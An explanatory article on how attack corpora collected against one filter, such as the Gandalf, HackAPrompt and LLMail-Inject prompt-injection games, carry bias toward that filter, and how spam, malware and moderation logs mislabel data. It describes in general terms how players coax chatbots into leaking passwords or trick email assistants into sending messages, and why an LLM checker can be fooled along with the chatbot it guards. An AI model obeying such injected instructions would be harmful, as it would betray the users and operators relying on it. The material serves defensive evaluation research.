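# Do attacks gathered against one filter generalize? Defender-specific bias in adversarial datasets

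## What is an attack corpus gathered against one filter, and who reuses it?

An attack corpus is a collection of attacks on a computer defense, such as a spam filter, a detector of malicious prompts or a chatbot told to keep a secret. Researchers and companies use such collections to train and test new defenses. But attackers wrote many of these attacks to get past one particular defense, often after watching earlier attempts fail. The collection therefore reflects that defense as well as the attackers, and a team that applies it to a different defense needs to know how well it generalizes.

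The online game Gandalf is a well-documented case. Players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, which each level guards with a different defense. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the game has been online since May 2023 and that more than a million players have sent it over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Lakera, the Zurich security company that runs the game, stores the attempts and publishes some of them. The company's *Gandalf* download page lists five datasets from the game and its spin-off, ranging from 140 to about 339,000 rows.

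Another company then used one of them to train a classifier. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* describes a small model from 2023 that reads a text and returns 1 for an attack and 0 for anything else. Its training data, about 30% attacks and 70% harmless prompts, includes a set of roughly 1,000 Gandalf attacks. Protect AI has since replaced the model with a second version, but this kind of reuse is common. The players wrote their attacks to get a password out of a chatbot, while the classifier only labels text and has no password to protect. Training on these attacks therefore does not guarantee that it learned to recognize attacks in general rather than those specific to Gandalf.

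### Terms

A *defender* is the filter, detector or guarded model that an attack tries to get past, such as a Gandalf level or Protect AI's classifier. The *source defender* is the one that the attacks in a corpus originally targeted, here a Gandalf level. A *receiving defender* is another one that somebody later trains or tests on that corpus, here the classifier. *Defender-specific bias* is the part of a corpus's content and difficulty that results from the choice of source defender. For example, if a level blocks a certain word and its players stop using it, the word's rarity in the corpus is defender-specific bias.

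Suppose a filter receives 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages, and flags 90 of the attacks and 3 of the harmless messages. Its *recall*, the share of attacks it catches, is 90%, and its miss rate is the remaining 10%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, is 3%. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but is unusable because it also flags every harmless message.

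The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If 10 of 100 attacks get past the filter and the chatbot obeys 4 of those, the miss rate is 10% and the ASR is 4%. The ASR also depends on what counts as an attack. Pfister and colleagues count whole sessions, in which a player may try many times, and report the share of attackers who never get through. That figure equals one minus the usual ASR only if every attacker tries just once.

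An *adaptive attack* is one designed or revised using knowledge of the defense or feedback from it, as when a Gandalf player rewords a request after a refusal. *Static replay* means testing a defense on stored attacks without adapting them to it, such as running last year's Gandalf prompts through a new filter. *Transfer* occurs when an attack written for one defender also succeeds against another, as when a prompt written for GPT-3.5 works on Claude.

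The same prompt can be part of an adaptive attack when it is collected and a static one when it is reused. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) calls a corpus adaptive if its attackers could see whether their attempts had worked and refine them. This describes only how the prompts were collected. A team that later runs the stored prompts against its own filter is doing static replay, however skilled the original attackers were.

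Most recent corpora concern two kinds of attack on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. *Prompt injection* works because an LLM receives its developer's instructions and outside text, such as an email it should summarize, in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker plants text that the model mistakes for an instruction. In an example from *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a spammer's email gets an inbox assistant to list that email first. In *jailbreaking*, the attacker, usually the user, tries to get an answer that the model's maker trained it to refuse for safety reasons.

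*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) separates the two roughly as above, while Pfister and colleagues call both "prompt attacks". They distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker types in, from indirect ones, which arrive in a document or web page that the model reads. Because usage varies, two corpora with the same label can contain rather different attacks.

### Three ways of building a corpus

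Public contests and games have produced the largest open collections. These include Gandalf and its spin-off Mosscap, which Lakera made with the AI Village for the hacker conference DEF CON. In Tensor Trust, each player writes a prompt to defend an imaginary bank account and attacks the accounts of others. HackAPrompt, a contest with $37,500 in prizes, gave some 2,800 participants ten tasks in which they had to override a model's instructions and make it output something else (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*). In LLMail-Inject, 839 participants sent emails to a simulated email assistant to try to make it send an unauthorized message.

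| Corpus | Source defenders | Attacker's goal | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf (version of late 2024) | Chatbots on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4, at six levels that run from no defense to a strict prompt, a word check and an LLM checker combined | Learn a password | 279,675 prompts | Pfister and colleagues |
| Mosscap | Chatbots with a password, at eight levels of difficulty | Learn a password | About 224,000 attempts | Fomin |
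| Tensor Trust | Defense prompts by other players, mostly on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Make the model grant access, or learn the access code | 126,808 attacks | Toyer and colleagues |
| HackAPrompt | Task prompts, some with word filters, on GPT-3, ChatGPT or FlanT5-XXL | A fixed phrase or a hidden key | Over 600,000 prompts | Schulhoff and colleagues |
| LLMail-Inject | An email assistant on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, behind a text classifier (Prompt Shield), a probe of the model's internal activations (TaskTracker), an LLM judge, special marking of outside text (Spotlighting), or all of these | An unauthorized email | 208,095 unique prompts | Abdelnabi and colleagues |

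The corpus sizes are hard to compare because some count every attempt and others count each distinct prompt once. The number of source defenders varies just as much. Tensor Trust has tens of thousands of defense prompts, but few models ran them. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defending model in 78% of the attacks on other players, Claude Instant in 13% and PaLM 2 in 8%. The defenses themselves varied more in a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) covers 137,063 chats against 44 defenses that teams had built, some with complex filters. The organizers released the defenses along with the chats.

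The goals in these games are artificial so that attempts can be scored automatically and nobody has to produce anything harmful. A program can check whether a password has leaked without a human judge. But this limits attacks to a narrow range of aims, which *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, from the security vendor HiddenLayer, lists among the weaknesses of public datasets.

In *model-in-the-loop collection*, people write examples while a model answers, and the collectors keep the examples it gets wrong. Schulhoff and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues (2019) and Bartolo and colleagues (2020) as earlier cases of people writing adversarial examples this way. The model is the source defender, and its errors also determine which examples enter the corpus. By contrast, the contests in the table kept failed attempts too.

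A closely related method, *adversarial filtering*, takes an existing dataset and removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model. Toyer and colleagues used it to turn their game's records into a benchmark. They paired attacks with defense prompts at random and kept the pairs in which the attack worked on at least two of three reference models.

The third way to gather attacks is to keep what a deployed filter receives. Spam filtering has long relied on this. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes how an operator trains a filter on hand-labeled messages, then labels newer messages and retrains it when spammers change tactics and accuracy falls. For prompt injection, such public data seems scarce. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes two of its sources, from Qualifire and deepset, as drawn from real deployment contexts, but together they supply only 802 examples,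 against 8,423 from its largest external source. Deployment data is appealing because real attackers want more than a place on a leaderboard, but it has gaps too.

### Who reuses them

The makers of these corpora intend them to be reused. Lakera's *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap* promised researchers the game's data before the conference began. HiddenLayer calls downloading a benchmark dataset a typical way to evaluate a defense against prompt injection.

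Some teams use the corpora as test data. *AprielGuard* (2025) presents a safety filter from the software company ServiceNow and scores it and several competitors on attacks from Gandalf. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tests its detectors on 1,000 submissions from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, and *CourtGuard* (2025) uses 5,000 from both phases.

*CourtGuard* samples from more than 460,000 entries and treats them all as attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that participants also sent messages just to see how the defenses reacted. A detector that correctly lets such a message through would be counted as missing an attack.

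Other teams train on these corpora. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) builds its classifiers on HackAPrompt prompts, after replacing the contest's target phrase with random strings of four to eight letters and digits. This sensible precaution removes the most obvious trace of the contest. Outsiders can hardly tell how common such training is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared prompt-injection detectors and found only two with enough published information to audit their training data. One of the two, from Horizon-Labs, has a public script that assembles its training set from public datasets.

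Reuse can also remove the record of which defender the attacks targeted. Fomin pools 18 datasets, about 105,000 samples, to study how well detectors generalize. Every Mosscap and Gandalf prompt in the pool has the same system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. Mosscap's players had faced eight levels of difficulty, but a detector given the pooled version receives their prompts without the defenses they were written against.

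### Data that depend on the filter

The problem is older than chatbots. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier C labels each message x as malicious or innocent. The adversary can change a malicious message x into another version, A(x), but cannot touch innocent mail. A change from x to x′ has a cost W(x, x′), since a spammer who garbles an advertisement too much sells nothing. Getting a message past C when C would have blocked it brings a gain ΔU. Let x\* be the cheapest version of x that C labels innocent. The adversary's best plan is then:

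A(x) = x\* if C labels x malicious and W(x, x\*) < ΔU; otherwise A(x) = x.

The spammer leaves spam unchanged if filter C already misses it or if disguising it would take too much effort. The spammer changes the rest with as little effort as possible, and only in the features C measures, because other changes wouldn't help it get past C. Against a different filter, the same spammer selling the same goods sends different mail. If the old filter looked only at wording and the new one looks only at links, the spam stored under the old filter has altered wording and its original links, so it would be a poor guide to what the new filter will receive.

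In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues objected that existing methods for data that drift over time do not let the drift be "a function of the classifier itself". Their own model gives the adversary complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek soon called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied attackers who must first learn about the classifier. Most contest players are attackers of this kind. Their attacks still depend on C, but only through what they found out about it.

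Pfister and colleagues express the same dependence in their notation, where attacker sessions come from a distribution with two subscripts, M for the application and D for its defense. A corpus is a sample for one M and one or a few Ds. A team that applies the corpus to its own defense D′ treats it as a sample for D′.

The harm, if any, depends on whether another defender uses the corpus for testing or for training. For testing, the attacks should be about as hard for that defender as the ones it will really face. Attacks aimed at a different filter may fail for that reason alone, and the score then overstates how strong the defense is. For training, the attacks don't need to be hard, as long as they contain patterns that recur in attacks on other systems.

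Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend different parts of LLMail-Inject for training classifiers and for stress-testing new defenses. For training, they suggest the roughly 29,000 prompts that made the assistant call its email tool, whether or not they were detected. For stress-testing, they suggest the roughly 3,000 that also evaded the defenses, though those defenses were the contest's own.

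## How does writing attacks against one filter shape what ends up in the corpus?

A source defender affects a corpus through selection and adaptation. *Selection* happens when collectors keep only the attacks that the defender missed. *Adaptation* happens earlier, when attackers drop what the defender blocks and write more of what gets through. Selection can happen even if the attackers never faced the defender, as when an operator sorts ten-year-old spam by whether a new filter catches it. Adaptation leaves traces even in a corpus that keeps every failed attempt.

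LLMail-Inject illustrates how severe selection can be. In the contest's first phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted about 24,400 submissions that got the email assistant to call its email tool with the right address and text. The defenses detected 21,400 of them. A corpus of complete successes would therefore keep only about 3,000, or one in eight.

The contents of the corpus also depend on how the collectors define a miss. About 180,000 submissions went undetected, but the assistant called its tool in only 4% of those cases, compared with 19% of the detected ones. An email can get past a detector simply because it contains little to detect. A corpus of everything the detectors let through would be sixty times larger than the corpus of complete successes, but its attacks would generally be much weaker.

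### Separating selection from adaptation

Pfister and colleagues make the difference precise by writing P_M,D for the distribution of attacker sessions against application M under defense D. Their notation also has a superscript, omitted here, that separates attackers from ordinary users. Two values summarize a session: the number of attacks sent and whether the defense blocked them all.

Here A is the source defender and B is the receiving defender. Attackers adapt to the defender they face, so the attack distributions P_M,A and P_M,B differ even if the same people attack both. The collector then selects from P_M,A, keeping only the attacks that succeeded against A.

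Few attack corpora let anyone measure the two effects separately, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have written without a filter. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) comes closer with a randomized experiment. It had crowdworkers write five questions about each of a set of short passages, for a task in which a model has to find the answer in the passage. It randomly assigned workers to fool a model called BERT, to fool another called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. Workers in the first two groups earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled their model.

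For each passage, the researchers counted the questions that had fooled BERT. They then built three sets with that many questions per passage: the questions that fooled BERT, a random sample of all attempts to fool it, and a random sample of questions written without a model. Differences between the two random samples come from adaptation, the effect of workers trying to fool BERT. Differences between the sample of all attempts and the successful questions come from selection, the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it.

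| | Written with no model | All attempts to fool BERT (sample) | Attempts that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's answers that match exactly | 32.5% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| Questions that begin with "when" | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| Questions that begin with "who" | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| Questions that begin with "what" | 416 | 492 | 587 |

The question counts are out of 1,130 in each set. Selection accounts for nearly all of the fall in BERT's score. The score dropped by less than 3 points when workers tried to fool BERT, and by another 29.6 when only the successful questions were kept. But the content of the questions changed about as much through adaptation as through selection. Of the 98 "when" questions that disappeared, 45 were lost because workers wrote fewer of them and 53 because the ones they wrote failed to fool BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at dates and that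 workers noticed. So a corpus that keeps the failed attempts avoids most of the fall in the score but still has a changed mix of attacks.

Questions about dates also became rarer among workers who faced ELECTRA, so that change is not specific to BERT. Both models had been trained on the same 23,100 questions. The increase in questions that need arithmetic or counting may be more specific to BERT. In samples of 100, their number rose from 7 to 18 when workers tried to fool BERT and stayed about level when they tried to fool ELECTRA, though samples that small are weak evidence.

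Attackers can adapt much more than these workers, who spent two or three minutes on a passage. In LLMail-Inject, the teams that succeeded made an average of 89 attempts against the text classifier and 506 against the LLM judge before they did. Between the contest's two phases, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. They later ran the same detectors over every prompt that had triggered the email tool in either phase, whether or not a defense had caught it at the time.

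The first version of the text classifier caught 60% of the prompts from phase 1 and 43% of those from phase 2. All three versions of TaskTracker, the activation probe, caught a larger share in phase 2, with the weakest rising from 76% to 90%. Selection by the detectors can't explain these changes, because the dataset kept the prompts they caught. The attackers had moved to prompts that were harder for the text classifier to detect and easier for TaskTracker. The phases also differed in their participants and in the instructions given to the assistant, so it's impossible to say which change was responsible.

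A source defender that keeps changing may produce a less narrow corpus. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) studies 20 rounds of collection, some of them against a model that the researchers updated after each round. The paper notes that an improving model gives writers a reason to invent new types of example, but warns that they may instead concentrate on a small set of unusual examples that are hard for models to learn.

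### What a second filter scores on the first one's misses

Suppose a corpus consists of exactly those attacks in a larger pool that filter A missed. Filter B's recall on this corpus is the probability that B catches an attack, given that A missed it. The attacks that A missed and B catches are all of A's misses minus the ones that both miss. Dividing by A's misses gives:

recall of B on the corpus = (P(A misses) − P(both miss)) / P(A misses) = 1 − P(both miss) / P(A misses)

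B's ordinary recall doesn't appear in this formula. What counts is how far B's errors overlap with A's:

- If the errors are independent, P(both miss) is P(A misses) times P(B misses). The formula reduces to 1 − P(B misses), which is B's ordinary recall, and the corpus is a fair test of B.
- If B tends to miss the same attacks as A, its recall on the corpus is lower than its ordinary recall. If it tends to miss different ones, its recall on the corpus is higher.
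- If the errors are identical, P(both miss) equals P(A misses), and the recall is zero.

Filter A itself always falls under the last case. It scores zero whether it missed half of all attacks or one in a million, so its score on the corpus doesn't measure its quality. Another filter's higher score there doesn't show that it is better than A. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) circles the results in its charts where the tested model is also the one the examples were written to fool.

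In practice, different models' errors usually overlap to some degree. RoBERTa, a third model in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, gave exactly the right answer to 28.6% of the sampled attempts to fool BERT, but to only 7.3% of those that had fooled it. If the models' errors were independent, the two figures would be about equal. Some of the overlap may come from questions whose recorded answer is wrong, since any good model will appear to get these wrong.

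One of Gandalf's defenses uses a second call to the same LLM to check whether the chatbot's answer gives the password away. Pfister and colleagues found this checker unexpectedly weak, partly, they think, because the chatbot and the checker share an LLM, so the same attacks work on both. In the open-ended chat version with GPT-3.5, 15% of players failed at the level with this checker, compared with 21% at an easier level without it. Only players who had passed the easier level could try the harder one, which lowers the harder level's failure rate. With GPT-4o-mini, the failure rate rose from 38% to 56%, so sharing an LLM doesn't make the errors identical.

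In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 attacks are overt and 300 are disguised. Filter A catches 95% of the overt attacks and 40% of the disguised ones, so it misses 35 overt attacks and 180 disguised ones. Those 215 misses become the corpus, and the share of disguised attacks rises from 30% in the original pool to 84% in the corpus.

Two other filters, B and C, are now tested. B catches 70% of overt attacks and 80% of disguised ones. C catches each type at the same rate as A. Within each type, B's errors and C's errors are each independent of A's.

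| Filter | Overt attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Recall on all 1,000 | Recall on A's 215 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 73% | 78% |
| C | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 49% |

C scores higher than B on the whole pool, but B scores much higher on the corpus. C's errors are independent of A's within overt attacks and within disguised ones, but they are correlated overall because both filters miss disguised attacks more often. If the errors were independent overall, C would have scored 78.5% on the corpus, the same as on the pool. B scores slightly higher on the corpus than on the pool because it is weakest on overt attacks, most of which A had removed.

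If the next thousand attacks have the same mix as the pool, a team that chooses B because of its score on the corpus will catch 730 of them, whereas C would have caught 785. But the mix is unlikely to stay the same, because attackers who face C will discover that disguises work and send more of them. Once disguised attacks exceed about 38% of the total, B becomes the better filter.

So the corpus might have led to the right choice here, but only because C happens to share A's weakness. A filter that catches 40% of overt attacks and 95% of disguised ones would score 86% on the corpus, the best result of all, although it would catch only 56.5% of the pool. An attacker could usually get past it with an overt attack.

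Knowing the ordinary recall of two filters hardly helps predict how one will score on the attacks the other missed. In the example, A misses 21.5% of attacks and B misses 27%, so by the formula B could catch anywhere from 0% to 100% of the attacks A missed, depending on how much their misses overlap. Measuring the overlap requires running the same attacks through both filters, as Pfister and colleagues later did with prompts from Gandalf. Measuring B's ordinary recall also requires the attacks that A caught, which a corpus of misses leaves out. *Dynabench* (2021) recommends testing models on ordinary data too, because adversarial collection with a model in the loop shifts the distribution.

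Selecting attacks by how well they work against several models seems to reduce each model's influence on which attacks are kept. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of 947 players to one of seven LLMs and collected 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. They resubmitted the successful attacks to all seven models and kept the 210 with the best average scores, spread evenly over ten applications at three levels of defense. They then ranked 34 LLMs by how well each withstood these attacks.

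As a check, they removed from each model's score the attacks that players had written against that same model. The ranking didn't change. This is good evidence that selection need not spoil a comparison, though scores can shift without changing the ranking. An attack that does well on average against seven models must also exploit a weakness that many of them share, so a model with a weakness of its own may seem more robust than it is.

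### Misses that disappear after retraining

Filter C in the example could be filter A retrained from a different random start. It would have the same strengths and weaknesses but miss some different attacks, so its score on the corpus would rise from 0% to 49% even though it was no better. Some attacks therefore end up in a corpus of misses because of chance in one training run.

Results from Kaushik and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. They retrained BERT on about half of its original data. The retrained model gave exactly correct answers to 8.4% of the questions that had fooled the original, and to 28.8% of the sampled attempts. The two figures would be about equal if all the original errors had been due to chance, and the first would be near zero if none had been. By that measure, retraining removed a little under a third of the difficulty, although the smaller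 training set makes the comparison imperfect.

A vendor that keeps the attacks its classifier missed, retrains the classifier, and tests it on those attacks again should expect a better score even if the new version has learned nothing about them.

Adversarial filtering can avoid much of this problem by retraining the model each round. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) defines a dataset as adversarial for a type of model, rather than for one trained copy, if the model does badly on each item after training on all the others. SWAG consists of multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene. In each round of filtering, Zellers and colleagues split the questions at random, trained a model on one part, and replaced wrong answers in the other part that the model classified correctly with ones it misclassified. Over many rounds, the filtering models' accuracy fell from about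 60% to near chance. No human attacker took part, so this is selection without adaptation, and an unlucky training run has much less influence on the dataset.

### Marks left by the rules of collection

Attackers' habits and contest rules also shape a corpus. People who get feedback usually reword their last attempt instead of starting over, which produces many near-duplicates. Gandalf's dataset from late 2024 has about 18 prompts per user, and removing exact repeats shrinks it by only 12%. Pfister and colleagues also offer a version with fewer near-duplicates, which keeps only each player's last prompt at each level, about 36,000 prompts in all.

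Five hundred rewordings of one email are closer to one observation than to five hundred. A filter will catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them, depending on whether it recognizes the pattern, so a score from such data looks more precise than it is. People who submit many attacks also have more influence on the score, and strong defenses demand the most persistence. Abdelnabi and colleagues advise splitting LLMail-Inject by team and phase, which helps keep near-copies from appearing in both the training and test data.

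Gandalf also ends a session when the player enters the right password, so the record contains the first weakness that each player found. If a defense has one obvious weakness and one subtle one, most players will exploit the obvious one. This stopping rule also means that stronger defenses produce a larger share of failed prompts. In the open-ended chat version with GPT-3.5, successful players needed an average of 1.4 prompts when there was no defense and 28.2 against the strict prompt. For the same number of successes, the stronger level therefore contributes about twenty times as many prompts. Only 24% of the players in that version got past all three middle levels to reach the last one, so the prompts there come from an unusually skilled or persistent group.

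Many players also knew what defenses they faced. Each Gandalf level opens with a hint about its defense. The LLMail-Inject organizers explained how their defenses worked, pointed to public descriptions of them, and reported after each submission which steps had succeeded. They kept some details secret, such as the exact system prompt. They argue that real attackers may well have such general knowledge too, which seems fair. But players could adapt before their first attempt, so keeping only first attempts would not remove the defender's influence.

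Finally, a fixed goal affects the techniques in a corpus as well as the vocabulary. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept to one main goal in LLMail-Inject because several would have spread the participants too thinly over 64 combinations of task, model and defense. Pfister and colleagues sort Gandalf's prompts into nine categories of technique, several of which make sense only when there is a secret to extract.

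The application also matters. After adjusting for the model and the level, Pfister and colleagues estimate that one category of attack succeeds about 50% of the time when the chatbot summarizes texts, but about 20% of the time in open-ended chat. Players with the same goal therefore have reason to write different attacks in the two settings. One team replaced HackAPrompt's target phrase with random strings, which removes the goal from the wording but doesn't change which techniques the players chose.

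## What does the log of a deployed filter leave out?

Contest organizers can check automatically whether an attack worked, but the operator of a working spam filter or prompt filter usually can't. The filter's log records the incoming messages and the filter's decisions, but someone has to read the messages to find out which decisions were right, and that is slow. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection, puts one analyst's limit at about 80 files a day.

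The log labels each message by the filter's decision, so a blocked newsletter is recorded as an attack and a missed attack is recorded as harmless. A missed attack stays mislabeled unless a recipient reports it, so attacks that work without being noticed probably stay mislabeled longest. The log also leaves out attackers who never tried because they expected to fail. If the filter blocks fewer messages one month, attackers may have given up or learned to get through, and the log looks the same either way.

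Outsiders can check such a log on the social network Bluesky, which publishes its posts and the labels from its moderation service. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a label records either a type of harm or an action, such as a takedown. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels from March to December 2025, then judged samples by hand against the platform's rules.

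The annotators judged 83.7% of 1,000 posts flagged by the service to be harmful, so they considered about one in six a false alarm. They also judged the 1,000 unflagged posts that most resembled the flagged ones, and found 34.6% harmful. A team that used the log's flags as labels would treat all of these unflagged posts as harmless examples.

The service's recall on the posts it had flagged is 100% by construction, but on 1,000 random posts it was 12%. That figure is rough because only 27 of the random posts were harmful. It also conflicts with the study's report that the service flagged six posts with no false alarms, which would make recall 22%. Under either figure, the service missed most of the harmful posts.

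Scoring filters against such a log also penalizes better ones. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the platform's full policy, flagged roughly 375 of the 1,000 lookalike posts, and the annotators agreed with about 300 of those flags. Scoring against the log would count all 375 as false positives.

### A filter graded by its own decisions

Filter A from the earlier example caught 95% of 700 overt attacks and 40% of 300 disguised ones. Suppose it ran as a live filter and also received 9,000 harmless messages, of which it blocked 1% by mistake. Its log would look like this:

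| What came in | In the log as attacks | In the log as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 700 overt attacks | 665 | 35 |
| 300 disguised attacks | 120 | 180 |
| 9,000 harmless messages | 90 | 8,910 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 |

Measured against this log, A has perfect recall and no false positives. A flawless filter, which flags all 1,000 attacks and nothing else, would have a recall of 90% (785 of 875) and a false positive rate of 2.4% (215 of 9,125), so the operator would conclude that A was better.

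Retraining on the log can make A's weakness worse. Suppose a new model can tell the three kinds of message apart and learns the more common label for each kind. It will block every overt attack and pass every harmless message, correcting A's occasional errors on both. But 180 of the 300 disguised attacks are labeled "harmless", so the new model will let all 300 through. Overall recall falls from 78.5% to 70%, and recall on disguised attacks from 40% to zero.

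If recipients had reported just 31 of the 180 missed attacks, most disguised attacks would have had the right label, and the new model would have caught all of them. Real models follow the majority label less exactly, but they also tend to average out random label errors and reproduce systematic ones.

### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant, so past decisions determine which outcomes are available for evaluating a new decision rule. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a lender. If an algorithm would refuse a loan that a loan officer granted, the repayment record shows who was right, but there is no such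 record for a loan that the algorithm would grant and the officer refused.

A filter's log can't record what a blocked attack would have done, and it often doesn't record what a missed attack did. Filters have an advantage over courts because an analyst can still read a blocked message and judge its intent. Labels for blocked messages are therefore missing partly because this review takes analysts' time.

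D'Amour, explaining results by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the size of the uncertainty when somebody compares a new system with the old one whose log they hold. Let ℓ be the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. The difference in the two systems' expected costs then lies within a range of width:

(1 + ℓ) × P(old system blocks, new system accepts)

Messages that both filters would treat the same way don't affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose that missed attacks and blocked harmless messages count equally as errors, and that 1% of all messages were blocked by the old filter but would be accepted by the new one. These messages make the new filter's error rate 1 percentage point lower than the old one's if they are all harmless, and 1 point higher if they are all attacks.

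The lender has no other uncertainty, because it eventually learns the outcome of every loan it grants. A filter operator who doesn't hear about missed attacks also doesn't know which of the messages that only the new filter would block are attacks. If those messages make up another 2% of traffic, the range grows from 1 point either way to 3.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes with experts' past decisions where the experts decided consistently and that consistency is likely to come from expertise. The idea transfers badly to automated filters, because a program gives the same answer to the same input every time, whether or not the answer is right.

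Dropping the unobserved cases doesn't solve the problem either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example of a one-parameter scoring rule trained only on cases that the current model accepted. The training loss on those cases keeps falling as the parameter grows, so training pushes the parameter to the end of its allowed range.

Malware researchers have tried letting detectors label their own new training data, but Amalapuram and colleagues warn that this can contaminate what the detector learns, an effect known as self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (2025) uses self-labeling to keep detectors up to date, but keeps only labels that the model is confident about. It requires more confidence for "benign" than for "malicious" because evasive malware can resemble benign software. On one Android dataset, the share of malware mislabeled as benign stayed well below the share of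 benign apps mislabeled as malware. The stricter threshold helps exclude doubtful "benign" labels, but not malware that the model confidently labels benign.

*SEED* instead sends an analyst the files that are most unfamiliar to the model. On a dataset of Windows malware, an existing method scored 0.795 (out of 1) with all its training labels and 0.613 with only some of them, while *SEED* scored 0.810 with partial labels. So an operator may not need to label every file if analysts label the ones where the filter is weakest.

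### When antivirus products supply the labels

Public malware datasets often take their labels from other defenders. VirusTotal, an online service, scans each file with about 70 antivirus products and reports how many flag it. Researchers choose the minimum number of detections for labeling a file as malware, and usually discard files that have some detections but fewer than the minimum.

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) shows that this threshold also selects which malware a dataset contains. In AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps, a threshold of four detections removes over 56% of the apps that aren't clearly benign. In another dataset, a threshold of 15 had kept mainly malware that many products already recognized. When the researchers rebuilt that dataset with a threshold of 2, a leading classifier's average score over time fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

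In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) sought the files that such datasets tend to lack. Their collection covers 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. It includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 products flagged at first, but that five or more unrelated products flagged in a scan at least 30 days after the first submission. The researchers kept near-duplicates from the same week out of the training and test sets.

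They trained a classifier on files from the first 52 weeks, then tested it once on ordinary malware from the last 12 weeks and once on the challenge set. Both tests used the same 303,000 benign files. ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random malicious file above a random benign one. PR AUC is the average precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, over all levels of recall.

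| Malicious files in the test | Number | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

Class balance explains part of the drop in PR AUC, but not all of it. Malware makes up half of the ordinary test and only 2% of the challenge test. But Joyce and colleagues also tested 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, against the same benign files, and the PR AUC was 0.90 even though malware was rarer still. ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on class balance, also fell. The chance of ranking a malicious file below a benign one rose from 0.3% on the ordinary test to 4.6% on the challenge test.

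So files that fooled the antivirus products were also harder to detect for a classifier that had played no part in choosing them. The set still misses the most evasive malware, because *EMBER2024* labels a file benign if no product flags it even at the later scan, and excludes a file that only a few products flag.

### Future data and too many attacks

A log is in time order, but researchers often shuffle such data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the classifier can learn from attacks that came after those in the test set. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *TESSERACT* on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malware. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

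With random splits, two well-known malware classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83. Training them on 2014 data and testing them on the next two years lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32. Random splits usually put some members of each malware family in the training data, whereas a deployed detector also has to classify families that didn't exist when it was trained.

Unrealistic class balance can hide this decline. When malware made up 90% of both training and test data, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96. Training mostly on malware makes a classifier more likely to flag any app, which raises recall, and a test set with few benign apps limits the number of false positives that result. The same classifiers scored only 0.45 and 0.30 on a realistic test set with 10% malware.

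These results have held up on newer data. An extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps over five years. One of the original classifiers fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and a neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. But correct splits aren't enough. Chow and colleagues compared two datasets that both follow *TESSERACT*'s rules and cover the same years, and five classifiers all scored higher on the same one. The datasets differed in detection thresholds, dates and the app stores they drew on.

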